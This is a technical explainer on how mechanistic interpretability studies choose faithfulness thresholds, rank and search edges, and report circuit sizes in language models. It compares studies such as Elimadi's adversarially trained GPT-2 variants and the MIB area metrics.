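Recent studies have used thresholds from 80% to 95%. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) searches for the attention heads that help language models close the right number of parentheses in computer code. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei et al., 2025) compares circuits before and after extra training that makes each token draw on far fewer other tokens. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a small model of children's stories in which only eight neurons per MLP block are active at a time. The table lists the reason each study gives where it introduces its threshold.

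| Study | Date | Threshold | Parts counted | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 2024 | 80% | Edges | Confidence that the circuit captures most of the mechanisms used |
| Veloso and Schütze | May 2026 | 80% | Edges | Follows the framework of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) |
| Hanna and colleagues | 2025 | 85% | Edges; also nodes and neurons | Almost all of the performance, without a long tail of weak parts |
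| Elimadi | September 2026 | 85%, with sizes also given at other levels | Edges | None |
| Rai and colleagues | July 2025 | 90% | Attention heads, counted separately at each token position | None |
| Draye and colleagues | December 2025 | 90% | Attention heads; attention edges | None |
| Korznikov and colleagues | October 2026 | 95% | MLP neurons | None |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so we can't rank them from lenient to strict. Rai and colleagues use the normalized-logit score, which equals 1 whenever the right answer still has the largest logit. They also keep every MLP block in the circuit. With this setup, a single attention head at one token position was enough to score 0.96 in GPT-2 small on prompts that need one closing parenthesis. A 90% threshold on this score may be easier to reach than an 85% threshold on the logit difference.

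Draye and colleagues require a circuit to keep 90% of the logit difference, but they try both zero ablation and mean ablation and report whichever gives smaller circuits. Korznikov and colleagues work with one prompt at a time. In their main example, a sentence about a hungry boy who goes looking for something to "eat", the full model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability when they set all the other neurons to zero. Setting only those 11 neurons to zero reduced the probability to about 20% of its original value. Their standard therefore tests whether a circuit is necessary as well as sufficient, while an 85% threshold tests only whether it is sufficient.

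The 80% threshold used by Tigges and colleagues could be stricter or more lenient than 85%, because they describe it as 80% of the whole model's performance and don't give a formula. Their corrupted IOI prompts make the other name the right answer. If the corruption exactly reverses the network's logit difference, a circuit that keeps 80% of the clean difference has a normalized faithfulness of 0.90. If 80% is instead the normalized score, the circuit needs to keep only 60% of the clean difference.

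The choice of threshold probably also depends on how large the resulting circuits are. Korznikov and colleagues designed their network so that its neurons would be easy to interpret. On 14 of 15 further prompts, they reached 95% within 50 neurons. The median circuit had 12 neurons, so circuits that meet a 95% threshold can still be small enough for a person to read. In Elimadi's version of GPT-2 small, the first circuit to pass 95% on IOI contained half of the network's edges. A researcher who wanted a small circuit in that network would have a practical reason to choose a lower threshold.

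### Other figures of 85%

Some figures of 85% in these papers refer to the accuracy of the intact model, not to how much a circuit recovers. Before looking for circuits, Elimadi required each adversarially trained model (one trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input) to prefer the right name on at least 85% of IOI prompts. The minimum for the model with ordinary training was 90%, and every model scored at least 99.4%. Hanna and colleagues report that the language model Gemma-2 2B, without any ablation, gives the right country for 85% of capital cities.

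Faithfulness is measured relative to what the full model does, so a circuit can be 85% faithful even if the model usually gets the task wrong. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the language model OLMo correctly names the object in a given box on only 42% of entity-tracking prompts. A circuit for this task can still reach 85%, since it only has to recover 85% of the full model's preference for the right object over one particular wrong one.

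### From convention to definition

Elimadi reports circuit sizes at several levels of faithfulness to avoid relying on "a single arbitrary threshold", but also treats 85% as the minimum for a subgraph to count as a circuit, and calls this minimum the "qualification gate" in the appendix. A subgraph below 85% is a "partial subgraph" that doesn't reproduce the behavior well enough.

The choice of cut-off can change which model appears to have the smaller circuit. Elimadi compares a version of GPT-2 small that received ordinary extra training with one that received adversarial training. On IOI, the ordinary model needs fewer edges at 70% faithfulness, but the adversarially trained model needs fewer at 90% and 95%. If 85% is a requirement for being a circuit, the comparison at 70% isn't about circuit size. Elimadi reports the 70% result openly, but the claim that the adversarially trained model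 never needs a larger circuit holds partly because the cut-off is above 70%.

The published scores don't show that anything special happens at 85%. Elimadi tested subgraphs of 16 sizes for each of two tasks in each of the two models, which gives 64 scores. None of them lies between 0.73 and 0.87, so a threshold of 75%, 80% or 85% would have accepted and rejected the same subgraphs. Without scores in that range, the experiment can't show whether a subgraph scoring 0.80 lacks something that one scoring 0.87 has.

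A subgraph that scores below 85% may still perform the task. In the ordinary model, the subgraph of 512 edges scores 0.73. If Elimadi's name swap exactly reverses the logit difference, this subgraph keeps 46% of the network's preference for the right name, so on average it still favors the right answer, but less strongly.

Under the same assumption, the two names are equally likely at a score of 0.5. This makes 0.5 a more natural boundary than 0.85 for this task, although it would be a very low standard for an explanation. It also wouldn't apply to Hanna and colleagues' version of IOI, where any score above about zero means that the circuit prefers the right name on average.

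Elimadi has a good reason to want some minimum, though it doesn't determine what the minimum should be. With 32 edges, the ordinary model's subgraph scores −1.08 on IOI, which is much worse than a network with only corrupted information. Calling that subgraph a circuit would make the term useless. Elimadi also reports the area under the whole faithfulness curve, which favors the ordinary model by 0.87 to 0.60. That figure includes many subgraphs that can't do the task, so it makes sense to keep it separate from the size of circuits that can.

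*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a formal definition that leaves the number open. It calls a circuit ε-faithful if its accuracy is at most ε below the full model's, where ε is a small tolerance that the researcher chooses. Anyone who uses the term has to state the tolerance, so readers can see that a different choice might have given a different circuit. The tolerance is an absolute difference in accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.15 is not generally the same as an 85% threshold. If the model is right 60% of the time, that tolerance permits a circuit that is right 45% of the time, which is 75% of the model's accuracy.

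If the definition of "circuit" required 85% faithfulness, some accepted circuits would no longer qualify, even without new evidence about the networks. For example, that definition would exclude a circuit from Tigges and colleagues' study that recovered 82% of performance. A 90% threshold would also exclude the original IOI circuit, based on the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported.

Using a fixed cut-off also assumes that the circuit with the higher score is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* ran each of several search methods 30 times per task and found exceptions even among circuits of the same size from the same method. In the pairs that faithfulness misranked for one of the methods, the higher-scoring circuit's held-out performance was an average of 11.75 percentage points lower than the other's when the replacement values were zeros. An 85% threshold could therefore reject a circuit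 that scores 0.84 but performs the task better than a circuit of equal size that scores 0.86.

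## How is the smallest passing circuit found, and how is its size reported?

To find a small circuit that reaches the threshold, researchers estimate how much each edge matters, rank the edges and keep the top $n$. They measure the faithfulness of that circuit and look for the smallest $n$ that passes. They rank edges because they can't test every possible circuit, since GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form more than $10^{9780}$ subgraphs. The size they report depends on how they carry out each step and on what they count.

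### Scoring the edges

Measuring indirect effects directly means corrupting one edge at a time and recording the change in the task metric, so GPT-2 small would need 32,491 runs for every batch of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_{v_{\text{in}}} M(x)$$

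where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $M$ is the task metric, and $x$ stands for the clean token vectors. The difference in brackets is how far the edge's value would move. The gradient is how quickly the metric changes as the input to $v$ changes, and multiplying the two predicts the change in the metric. Two forward passes give every node's outputs and one backward pass gives every gradient, however many edges there are.

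The prediction assumes that the metric changes linearly, so it can be badly wrong where the metric is flat. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals that number up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero and ranks it last.

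In 2024, Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to deal with this problem. It blends the corrupted token vectors $x'$ with the clean ones in $K$ steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{v_{\text{in}}} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\right)$$

If the edge's value in the example changes in proportion to the blend, its values at the five steps are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and zero at the other points, so the average slope is 0.2 and the score is −0.6. The score is still some way from −1, but the edge no longer looks useless.

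Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Three steps worked about as well in their tests. Averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts also worked well, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject-verb agreement.

On the six tasks in the 2024 study, EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects that Hanna and colleagues measured by patching edges one at a time. Its ranking of the full list of edges matched the measured ranking less closely than EAP's did, but it matched better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for choosing a circuit. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task.

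The scoring method can determine whether any small circuit passes. On IOI, the faithfulness of circuits built from measured effects quickly rose above 0.8, while that of circuits built from EAP-IG scores leveled off at about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues later needed a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness for every task, and took the smallest they had found for each. Some of these circuits came from measured effects and others from EAP-IG with KL divergence as the metric. The sizes of two circuits from that study may therefore reflect different rankings.

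Elimadi's EAP-IG circuits for IOI do better, reaching a faithfulness of 0.87 with 1,000 edges in the model that had ordinary extra training. Part of the gap may come from the name swap Elimadi uses, which can turn a plain ratio of 0.60 into a faithfulness of 0.80.

### Choosing which edges to keep

An edge that works against the right answer has an indirect effect of the opposite sign to one that supports it. Researchers can rank edges by signed score, which puts opposing edges at the bottom, or by absolute score, which puts the strongest of them near the top. The choice affects circuit size. Suppose a network has five edges that contribute 0.50, −0.35, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25 to faithfulness, and that the contributions simply add up. If edges are added in signed order, faithfulness goes from 0.50 to 0.80 to 1.10, so three edges are enough to pass an 85% threshold. In absolute order, it goes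 from 0.50 to 0.15, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.00, so the circuit needs all five.

Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores in their 2024 and 2025 studies so that opposing edges can enter the circuit, though they note that signed scores would give better-performing circuits. Elimadi also uses absolute scores and suspects that this choice explains the negative faithfulness of very small circuits. On IOI, the circuit with only the top-ranked edge has a faithfulness of −0.97.

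The top $n$ edges may also fail to connect. In the earlier toy network with an attention head $A$, an MLP block $B$ and an output, suppose the edge from the input to $A$ has a score of 0.8, $B$ to the output 0.7, the input to $B$ 0.5, and $A$ to $B$ 0.4, with the other two edges near zero. The top two edges lead into $A$ and out of $B$, so no clean information can travel from the input to the output.

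The 2024 study avoids most such failures with a greedy search that builds the circuit backward from the output. At each step, the search adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. In the toy network, it adds the edge from $B$ to the output and then the edge from the input to $B$, which together make a complete path. Every edge it adds is on a path to the output, though some nodes may still have no incoming edges.

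Hanna and colleagues then prune the circuit by repeatedly deleting nodes that have no incoming or no outgoing edges, so it can end up with fewer than the $n$ edges they asked for. For subject-verb agreement, pruning cut 1,000 edges to 807 with EAP, 916 with EAP-IG, and 970 with EAP-IG and KL divergence. When EAP chose 100 or 200 edges, pruning removed all of them. A study that prunes its circuits should therefore report how many edges remain.

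Greedy search gave more faithful circuits than the plain top $n$ in the 2024 study, but the 2025 study of ten tasks and Elimadi both use the plain top $n$. As a check, Elimadi also rebuilt the circuits with a greedy method that keeps them connected. On IOI, this raised the area under the EAP-IG faithfulness curve by 0.81, a large change given original areas of 0.87 and 0.60 for the two models. Elimadi's reported sizes come from the plain top $n$, so greedy selection might have reached 85% with fewer edges.

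### Searching for the smallest number that passes

Researchers rank the edges once, but they have to test faithfulness over all the prompts for every value of $n$ they try. Hanna and colleagues found that these tests were the slowest part of the process in larger models. Researchers therefore tend to test only some sizes. The 2024 study tried 30 to 100 edges in steps of 10, and then larger circuits in steps of 100. Elimadi tried 16 sizes, each roughly double the one before. The 2025 study doesn't describe its search method.

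Binary search is a faster way to cover every size. It tests the middle of a range, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. About 15 tests would narrow GPT-2 small's 32,491 possible sizes down to one. But this works reliably only if adding edges never turns a passing circuit into a failing one. Two of Elimadi's faithfulness curves show that it can:

| Edges kept | IOI, adversarially trained model | Greater-Than, ordinary model |
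|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.09 | 0.88 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Suppose we want the smallest IOI circuit with a faithfulness of at least 95%, and we consider only sizes from 1,000 to 8,000 edges. A scan from below tries 1,000, which fails, then 2,000, which passes, and returns 2,000. A binary search might begin with 4,000. That circuit scores 0.92, so the search discards it and everything smaller, including the 2,000-edge circuit that would have passed. It then tries 8,000, which passes, and returns a size four times as large as the scan's. The binary search would also have returned 2,000 if it had started there.

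Elimadi scans from below, so the published figure is 2,000. For Greater-Than, the direction of the search could matter even more. With a 90% threshold, a scan from below stops at 256 edges, because that circuit scores 0.92. A scan from above stops at 8,000, because the circuits with 16,000 and 8,000 edges pass and the one with 4,000 fails. The two answers differ by a factor of 31, even though the model, ranking and prompts are the same.

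Scanning the tested sizes from smallest to largest finds the smallest circuit that passes. Scanning from largest to smallest finds the size at and above which every tested circuit passes. The second size is useful because the smallest passing circuit might pass only by leaving out edges that would lower its score. At 85%, both scans give the same size for all four curves that Elimadi reports, since none of them falls back below 0.85 after reaching it.

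Testing a limited number of sizes also means that the smallest passing size is known only to within an interval. In the ordinary model, 512 edges score 0.73 on IOI and 1,000 edges score 0.87. Elimadi reports a size of 1,000, but says that the threshold could be crossed anywhere above 512 and up to 1,000 edges, or between 1.6% and 3.1% of the graph. The adversarially trained model also fails at 512 and passes at 1,000. We can't conclude that the two circuits are the same size, because one model might need 520 edges and the other 990.

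Even this interval assumes that the curve doesn't briefly rise above the threshold between two smaller sizes that both failed. For the 85% circuit in the ordinary model, a circuit with between 256 and 512 edges might pass. A finer grid would reduce this concern. After finding that 1,000 edges pass and 512 fail, a researcher could test the sizes between them in steps of 50 with only nine more tests.

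### The smallest circuit found and the smallest that exists

Even if researchers tested every $n$, they would find only the smallest passing circuit for one ranking of the edges. A smaller circuit might combine the edges ranked 1st, 40th and 3,000th. Elimadi describes the reported size as the smallest that a fixed algorithm recovers and "not a global minimum over every possible circuit". The reported size is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest passing circuit.

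Finding the true minimum is computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study problems such as finding a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. They prove that many versions are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't generally remove the difficulty. Many of the problems are also hard to approximate, so researchers can't count on a fast method that always gets close to the minimum.

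These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the units, so the smallest circuit may still be easy to find in some particular trained network. But the results mean that researchers who claim to have found the smallest circuit need evidence beyond the fact that their search stopped there.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what such evidence could look like. They distinguish four claims that a researcher might make by calling a circuit minimal, from weakest to strongest:

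- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it fail.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components makes it fail.
- **Cardinally minimal:** no passing circuit in the whole network has fewer components.

One of their proofs uses a small network to show why removing components one at a time isn't enough. In simplified form, the network's output is $a - b + c$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal the input $x$ whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1, so the full network outputs $x$. Setting $a$ or $c$ to zero changes the output to 0, and setting $b$ to zero changes it to $2x$, so all three components look indispensable. But if we remove $a$ and $b$ together, $c$ still gives the right output, so the smallest circuit has one component instead of three.

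Binary search guarantees only quasi-minimality. When it ends, a circuit of $n$ edges has passed and one of $n - 1$ edges has failed, so we know that the circuit needs its lowest-ranked edge, but not whether it needs any of the others. A coarse grid doesn't guarantee even that, because it can skip the circuit one edge smaller than the one that passed. Elimadi, for example, tested circuits of 512 and 1,000 edges, but not one of 999.

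Stronger guarantees take many more tests. To find a locally minimal circuit, researchers can go through the edges one at a time, delete each one the circuit can do without, and repeat until they complete a sweep without deleting any. In GPT-2 small, this could take up to 528 million faithfulness tests. Hadad and colleagues prove that one sweep is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that a passing circuit still passes when components are added. Tests that use an ordinary faithfulness threshold aren't monotonic. In Elimadi's adversarially trained model, the 4,000-edge IOI circuit contains the 2,000-edge circuit, but only the smaller one reaches 95% faithfulness.

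Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit's output must stay within a fixed distance of the network's for every input in a small region around an example. This must hold for every set of replacement values that inputs from a region at least as large could produce. Neural network verification software checks these infinitely many cases by calculating limits on what the network can output.

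They can also prove that a circuit is the smallest possible in some cases, using blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the network fail the test. Every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. A passing circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set of components that includes a member of every known blocking set. If that set also passes the test, no smaller circuit exists.

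These methods have so far been tried only on four small vision networks, with between 8 and 72 components each. The components are image filters in three of the networks and neurons in the fourth, which reads handwritten digits. In one experiment, finding a circuit with a guarantee for a region of inputs took about 10 minutes for the digit network and 50 minutes for the largest network. The ordinary search, which tests only sample images, took less than a second on both.

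They tested the method for finding the smallest possible circuit only on the digit network, which has just over 30 neurons. They ran it on 50 images, one at a time, and looked only for blocking sets of up to three neurons. Even so, each image required thousands of verification queries. In some cases, the result was provably the smallest circuit. This is an advance on searches that offer no guarantee, but finding a circuit for one image in a network of about 30 neurons is a much smaller problem than finding one for hundreds of sentences in a language model with thousands or millions of edges.

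### Edges, nodes and percentages

The unit that researchers count can affect a circuit's reported size more than any choice in the search. In the 2025 study, average edge circuit sizes ranged from 0.71% to 3.00% of the graph. When Hanna and colleagues searched for node circuits with the same tasks, models and threshold, the circuits contained about 25% of the nodes on average.

An edge circuit can include one connection from an attention head and leave out hundreds of others, but a node circuit has to include or exclude the whole head. Including the head is essentially the same as including all its outgoing edges. If a task needs one connection from each of many heads, its edge circuit will be a small percentage of the graph and its node circuit a large one. The larger size of the node circuits is therefore not evidence that the tasks need more of the network.

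Smaller units don't always lead to smaller percentages, though. Hanna and colleagues also looked for circuits made of neurons, their term for the individual numbers in each node's output vector. As a percentage of the network, these circuits were closer in size to the node circuits than to the edge circuits. There is therefore no simple rule for converting a percentage for one unit into a percentage for another.

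A percentage also doesn't show how many parts there are to understand. In GPT-2 small, 1,000 edges make up 3.1% of the graph. A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, such as Llama-3 8B, has about 1.6 million edges if we count them the same way, so a circuit of 10,000 edges is only 0.6% of its graph. That percentage is a fifth of the GPT-2 circuit's, but tracing what each edge does would take ten times as much work.

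Hanna and colleagues give only percentages. If the 0.71% average for subject-verb agreement held exactly in Llama-3 8B, that circuit would have about 11,000 edges, and a 3.00% circuit for naming an object's color would have about 48,000. Both are small parts of the model but too large to study edge by edge. The percentage helps show how localized a task is, but the edge count is more useful for judging whether we could understand the circuit.

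### The MLP edges that the tasks share

Part of each circuit has little to do with its particular task. Hanna and colleagues found that all of a model's MLP blocks were in every circuit. Almost all the edges shared by all the tasks' circuits connected one MLP block to another, even though the models have far more attention heads than MLP blocks. These shared edges, which the researchers call an "MLP backbone", ran through the whole depth of the models, so they can't just be an early stage that processes the input.

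When they excluded this shared network, the circuits shrank to half their previous size or less. That result is hard to reconcile with their other figures if they removed only the edges found in every circuit. Those edges can make up at most 0.71% of the graph, the average size of the agreement circuit. Removing them from the color-naming circuit, which contains 3.00% of the graph, would leave at least 2.29%, or about three quarters of the circuit. They may have excluded a broader set, such as all edges between MLP blocks, but they don't specify which edges they removed.

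Whichever edges they removed, the result shows that a circuit's size depends heavily on whether it includes general-purpose parts of the network. Including these parts could also change comparisons between tasks. The color-naming circuit is about 4.2 times as large as the agreement circuit. If both contained the same shared edges, equal to 0.5% of the graph, the task-specific parts would be 2.50% and 0.21% of the graph, a ratio of almost 12. A study that compares circuit sizes should therefore report them both with and without the shared edges.

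Removing the shared network had much less effect on the overlap between circuits. The median intersection over union between two tasks' circuits fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

### What a complete size statement contains

To interpret a circuit size, a reader needs to know the unit, the count, the percentage, the threshold and the faithfulness formula. The reader also needs to know what replaced the values outside the circuit, how the researchers ranked and searched the edges, which prompts they used, and how much the size varies when they repeat the procedure. The table shows how much of this information two studies provide.

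| | Elimadi, ordinary model on IOI | Hanna and colleagues, 2025, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Edges | Edges; separately, nodes and neurons |
| Count | 1,000 of 32,491 (512 failed) | Not given |
| Percentage | 3.1% | 0.71% to 3.00% for edges, averaged over five models |
| Threshold | 85%, with four others for comparison | 85% |
| Formula | Normalized faithfulness, using the logit difference | Normalized faithfulness, using a logit or probability difference |
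| Replacement values | From prompts with the names swapped | From corrupted prompts specific to each task |
| Ranking | EAP-IG, absolute scores | EAP-IG, absolute scores |
| Search | 16 sizes, scanned from below | Smallest $n$ that passes; method not described |
| Prompts | 200 | 500 per task |
| Spread | Not measured | Not given |

Neither study reports how much circuit size varies. Elimadi ran the circuit search once per model on a single set of prompts, and says that the study didn't repeat it with other prompts or measure variation between training runs with different random seeds. The 2025 study averages each task's circuit size over five models, but the average doesn't show how much the sizes differed between models. An average of 3% could mean circuits close to 3% in all five models, or 1% in four and 11% in the fifth.

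Of Elimadi's nine versions of GPT-2 small, which differ in their extra training, eight first reach 85% on IOI at 1,000 edges and one at 2,000, so the ordinary model's 1,000-edge result is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. But the smallest passing circuits in those eight could still differ in size by almost a factor of two, because Elimadi tested no sizes between 512 and 1,000 edges.

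## How much does the reported size change when the threshold moves?

Raising the threshold by a few points can leave a circuit's size almost unchanged or make it several times larger. The effect depends on the shape of the faithfulness curve, which plots faithfulness against the number of edges kept.

### The shape of a faithfulness curve

Elimadi's IOI curve for the version of GPT-2 small with ordinary extra training is a typical example. Every circuit with 64 edges or fewer scores below zero. Faithfulness then climbs from 0.13 with 128 edges to 0.87 with 1,000. The curve then flattens, and multiplying the number of edges by eight raises the score only to 0.91. The last few percentage points come from edges in the bottom three quarters of the ranking.

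On other tasks the curve starts flat instead of negative. The same model's Greater-Than circuits score 0.00 with one to eight edges, probably because those edges don't form a complete path from the input to the output. The curve starts to rise steeply once the circuit has complete paths.

Suppose that faithfulness rises by $s$ each time the number of edges doubles. Raising the threshold by $\Delta$ then multiplies the circuit's size by about

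$$2^{\Delta/s}.$$

Between 512 and 1,000 edges, $s$ is about 0.145 in the ordinary model, so raising the threshold by one percentage point requires about 5% more edges. Between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, $s$ is about 0.013, and the same increase requires about 68% more edges.

An error in measured faithfulness has the same effect as a change in the threshold. The ordinary model's circuits with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 edges score 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, so the reported circuit size at a 90% threshold is 4,000 edges. It would be 2,000 if every score were one point higher, 8,000 if every score were one point lower, and 16,000 if every score were two points lower. On this plateau, faithfulness must therefore be measured very precisely to determine the circuit size.

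A coarse grid of circuit sizes can hide such changes. Veloso and Schütze tested circuits in steps of 10,000 edges, less than 1% of the graph in their models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold could therefore move the true size from 500 edges to 9,500 without changing the reported size.

### Two versions of GPT-2 at five thresholds

Elimadi wanted to know whether a model with simpler internal representations also has smaller circuits. He trained two versions of GPT-2 small, one normally and one adversarially, on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. For the adversarial version, he used a ten-step search for small changes to the token vectors that would make the model's predictions as bad as possible. Half of the training objective came from predictions on these altered vectors.

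The adversarial training did change the representations. Elimadi examined them with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. On IOI prompts, 1,196 features were active in the adversarially trained model and 1,612 in the ordinary one. Both models still gave the right name the higher score on more than 99% of prompts, so a difference in circuit size couldn't be due to one of them failing at the task.

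The table gives the smallest tested size at which each model's IOI circuit reached each of five thresholds.

| Faithfulness threshold | Ordinary model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges (1.6% of the graph) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

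With a 70% threshold, we would conclude that adversarial training makes the IOI circuit larger. With 85%, it seems to make no difference, and with 95% it seems to make the circuit eight times smaller.

The two curves differ even though they tie at 85%. The ordinary model's faithfulness is higher with 512 edges (0.73 versus 0.61) but lower with 1,000 edges (0.87 versus 0.91). If we draw straight lines between these points, the curves cross at a faithfulness of about 0.84, which happens to be just below the 85% threshold.

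Each circuit size is known only to within one step of the grid, so the true ratio between the two models' circuit sizes could be from about 4 to 16 at the 95% threshold and from about 2 to 8 at the 90% threshold.

Elimadi repeated the comparison with five more adversarially trained models, which differed in the strength of the attack and its weight in training. All six needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%. The result was similar for another pair of models trained on a different collection of web text. The ordinary model needed 4,000 edges at 90% and 8,000 at 95%, while the adversarially trained one needed 1,000 and 2,000.

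The result at 70% is less consistent. Five of the six adversarially trained models needed more edges than the ordinary model, and one needed the same number. In the pair trained on different text, the adversarially trained model needed 512 edges and the ordinary model needed 1,000. The evidence that adversarial training shrinks high-faithfulness circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges low-faithfulness ones.

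The six comparisons also share a single ordinary model, which matters because the second ordinary model's 95% circuit was half the size of the first's. All the models are versions of GPT-2 small, and Elimadi matched their performance only on IOI. He matched them on accuracy, which can be the same in two models with quite different logit differences.

Other comparisons of circuit sizes may depend on the threshold just as much. At their 90% threshold, Draye and colleagues found that training for sparser attention reduced the number of heads in a circuit by a factor of 1.4 to 4.5 and the number of attention edges by a factor of 5.4 to 97, depending on the task and model. They also plot the full curves, so readers can see what a different threshold would give.

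### When no small circuit passes

Some faithfulness curves have no steep part near the beginning. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski, 2026) studied three vision-language models, which answered questions about images, such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. The corrupted input kept the question but used an image in which the objects had swapped places.

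Stöhr and colleagues patched each attention head's clean output into the corrupted run and ranked the heads by how much this restored the original answer. They then kept the top-ranked heads and ablated the others in the part of the model that processes language. Most of these circuits had a faithfulness of about zero, and faithfulness exceeded 50% only when the circuit contained 71% to 100% of the heads. The exact threshold matters little here, because a circuit would need at least 71% of the heads to pass any threshold above 50%, including 85%.

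The inverse test gave very different results. The table shows the median number of heads, over 12 sets of images, that Stöhr and colleagues had to ablate to remove at least 90% of the logit difference.

| Model | Heads in the language part | Top-ranked heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 272 | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 832 | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 |

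The ranking clearly identifies heads that the task depends on. But random rankings did about as well in the sufficiency test, with faithfulness passing 0.5 when the circuit contained 70% to 100% of the heads. The size of the sufficient circuit is therefore almost no guide to which heads matter for judging directions.

The choice of ablation may explain part of this. Stöhr and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with one average for all image tokens and another for all text tokens, so an ablated head has the same output at every word of the question. To pass, a circuit would need the heads that read the question and recognize the objects, as well as those that compare positions. The ranking is unlikely to find the heads that read the question, because the question is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Replacement values from the swapped image would have kept this shared information,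 and a much smaller circuit might have passed.

Some of the individual curves are also unreliable. On two image sets that test whether one object is in front of or behind another, Gemma3-4B was right only about half the time, which is chance. This made the denominator in the faithfulness formula small and the scores erratic.

Stöhr and colleagues amplified the signals about direction in the few heads that the inverse test identified, and the models' average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points. If they had only looked for a circuit with faithfulness above 85%, they would have reported most of the network without singling out these heads.

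### The area under the curve

One alternative to a threshold is to summarize the whole curve with a single number. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of tests for comparing circuit-finding methods, has two such measures. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used them to score entries in a competition. They are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

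$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk$$

where $F(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's edges. CPR is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so a perfect score is 0. The benchmark estimates both areas from nine circuits, which contain between 0.1% and 50% of the graph.

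MIB also puts circuits made of edges, nodes and neurons on the same scale. It counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only half of the numbers in a node's output vector, each of those edges counts as half an edge.

An area such as CMD doesn't determine how large a circuit has to be. Suppose one model's faithfulness curve jumps to 0.9 at 1% of the edges and stays there until the circuit includes the whole network. Another model's curve stays at 0 until 10% of the edges and then jumps to 1. Their CMD scores are nearly equal, at 0.109 and 0.100, but the first model's circuit is a tenth the size of the second's at an 85% threshold and ten times its size at a 95% threshold.

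CPR and CMD also depend mostly on very large subgraphs, because circuits with up to 5% of the edges, which include most of what researchers would call a circuit, take up only a twentieth of the horizontal axis. Elimadi instead plots the number of edges on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling equal weight. The areas mentioned earlier, 0.87 for the ordinary model and 0.60 for the adversarially trained one, use this scale, on which a curve that stayed at 1 would have an area of 10.4.

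So the ordinary model has the larger area, even though it needs far more edges at the 90% and 95% thresholds. Its lead comes entirely from circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges; above that size, the adversarially trained model's area is larger by about 0.14. If we recalculate the areas from Elimadi's scores with edges on a linear scale, as in MIB, the adversarially trained model has the larger total area, about 0.96 compared with 0.94. The choice of axis can therefore change the result, just as the choice of threshold can.

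CPR can also be far above 1, because circuits that outperform the full model raise it. In the competition's results, EAP-IG's IOI circuits for Gemma-2 2B had a CPR of 3.20. CMD counts such overshooting as error, so it is the better measure of how closely a circuit matches the network. For comparison, Arad and colleagues report a CMD of about 0.7 for random rankings in the language models. CMD would be 0.75 if all nine circuits scored zero and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1 at the full graph.

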